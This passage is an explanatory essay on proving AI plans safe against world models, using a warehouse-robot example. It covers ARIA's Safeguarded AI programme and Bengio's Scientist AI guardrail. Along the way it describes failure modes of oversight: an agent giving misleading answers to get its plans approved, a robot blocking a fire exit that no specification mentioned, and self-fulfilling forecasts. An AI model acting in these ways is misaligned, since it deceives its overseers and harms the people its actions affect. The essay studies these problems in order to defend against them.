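People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what people might do, without giving probabilities, and having the verifier check every possibility. If workers may crowd the aisle at any time, the 0.5 becomes 1 and the risk is at most 0.02, so the plan only just passes. If they may also step directly in front of the robot, the 0.4 becomes 1 too, the upper bound on the risk rises to 0.05, and the plan fails. Assuming less about people makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but fewer plans qualify for it.

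The proof is about the model, so errors in the model weaken it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, this guarantees only a 37% probability of safety. Guaranteeing 99.9% requires an ε of about one in a million. The true probability may be much higher, because many model errors do no harm.

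Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, such as Veo or SafePred's language model. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

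One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough for oversight. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would be evidence that accurate models are possible. The second reply suggests only that an accurate model could exist inside such an AI. People may still be unable to build one or check it.

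### Modelling only what the specification mentions

The world model does not have to be complete. It needs to predict what the specification mentions, for the outputs that the AI is able to produce. If Π is the set of plans the AI can output, a proof of safety is sound when the model never understates the risk:

P̂(violation | do(π)) ≥ P(violation | do(π)) for every π in Π

This is similar to value equivalence with a "reward" of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, but value equivalence requires the two sides to be equal. A model that estimates the bump risk at 0.3 when it is really 0.2 meets the safety condition, but it causes some good plans to be rejected.

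The delivery-only model from the section on value equivalence fails the condition because it doesn't estimate the risk of bumps. A model that tracked only bumps could meet the condition, and the robot could still plan its deliveries with its own model.

Engineers can simplify the task by restricting Π. If the AI can only choose between two routes, the model only has to estimate the risk of a bump on each route. If the AI can also send messages to staff, the model has to predict what workers would do after reading any message the AI might write.

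Critics doubt that this approach saves much, because the variables in a specification depend on so many others. The risk of a bump, for example, depends on shift patterns, wet floors and how tired the workers are. Defenders answer that engineers already prove useful things with partial models. For example, they can show, without modelling the whole climate, that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain strength. A detailed model of the human body might similarly show whether a new drug is toxic, even if the model leaves out a lot of information contained in the AI that designed the drug.

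How much engineers need to know about the world depends on the specification. They need to know little to prove that an AI never sends data outside one channel, but a great deal to prove that it never harms anyone.

Harms that nobody specified are a problem for both kinds of model. Suppose the robot can shorten its trips by leaving empty crates in front of a fire exit. A value-equivalent model leaves out the blocked exit because it doesn't affect the reward. A specification that mentions only bumps doesn't cover it either, so the verifier can produce a valid proof that the plan is "safe". The written specification's advantage is that anyone can read it and notice that fire exits are missing. A broader rule, such as leaving everything as it was, would rule out the crates, but the model would then have to track everything the robot might disturb, which removes most of the saving.

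### The programme in 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards problems where the model is easier to get right. Dalrymple suggested in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a first demonstration could be a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

By May 2026, the programme was focusing first on cybersecurity, according to Ammann, and was due to end in late 2027. Software suits this kind of proof because its behaviour follows from its code, so the model can be almost exact. Later applications, such as balancing an energy grid, would need models of physical systems and of the people who use them.

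Ammann expects AI to write most of the proofs, which leaves people to check the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Its goals also include monitors that compare new observations with the model while a system is running, so that operators learn when an assumption no longer holds.

Proofs about learned models are a more distant goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should learn a predictive model and build a simpler symbolic version alongside it. If engineers can measure the error the simplification introduces, they can account for it when they prove properties of the symbolic version. So far the proposal is a research vision that draws on separate results.

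### A predictor with no agent attached

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to separate the world model from any policy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", made up of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It would have no goals of its own. People could use it for research, including research on AI safety, or as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea.

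The argument for overseeing an agent with a separate world model depends largely on how the world model would be trained. An agent trained to earn reward or please people may learn to give misleading answers that get its plans approved. A world model trained only to explain observations isn't rewarded based on which plans people approve, so there is less reason to expect its errors to favour an agent's goals. But it could still share an agent's factual errors if both learned from the same data.

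Keeping several theories could also make the guardrail more cautious. Suppose workers have just polished the floor of the short aisle. One theory, with probability 0.9, puts the bump risk at 0.001. Another, with probability 0.1, says that the robot will skid and puts it at 0.5. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report 0.001. The weighted average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051

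which would fail a limit of 0.02. Considering every possible theory is far too much computation, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe how neural networks could learn to sample theories roughly in proportion to their probability.

Sceptics ask why this would work better than an ordinary ensemble. If all the theories come from networks that generalise in similar ways, they may all leave out the skid, and their average will then be wrong with high confidence. More computing power brings the system closer to the exact calculation, but it does not add a theory to which that calculation assigns almost no probability. The system would also have to report honestly what its theories imply, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

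**Predictions can change what they predict.** Suppose the warehouse posts the predicted bump risk at the entrance to the aisle. If the posted figure is above 0.1, workers take care and the true risk is 0.05. Otherwise they don't, and the true risk is 0.2, so no posted figure can be correct.

Some predictions make themselves true. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Training a system for accuracy on published forecasts could favour forecasts that bring about whichever outcome is easier to predict, even if it is the worse one. Developers can reduce this danger by scoring only forecasts that nobody acted on, or by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. But an answer to that question may stop being correct once someone reads it and acts on it.

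**A guardrail's world model must include the agent it supervises.** Whether an action is safe can depend on what the agent does next. For example, a robot that stops in a loading bay is harmless if it leaves within a minute but dangerous if it is still there when the forklifts arrive. The guardrail therefore needs to model the agent's policy, even though its world model was supposed to be separate from that policy, and its predictions may be poor if the agent is more capable than the guardrail. If the guardrail instead allowed for anything the agent might do next, it would have to block almost every action, because almost any action could be followed by a dangerous one.

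A good predictor of people can also reproduce their plans. If someone asks it what an expert hacker would type next, the most accurate answer may be a working attack, even though the predictor has no goal of attacking anything.

**Someone must still act on the predictions.** A short program could query the predictor about every available action and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Together, the program and the predictor would be an agent, and a company under competitive pressure might well build one. Using the predictor only as a guardrail avoids this, but another AI then chooses the actions, and the guardrail is subject to the false alarms and shared errors described above. People also have to decide how much risk to accept, because even an accurate estimate of 0.01 for a bump does not settle whether the parcel is worth delivering.
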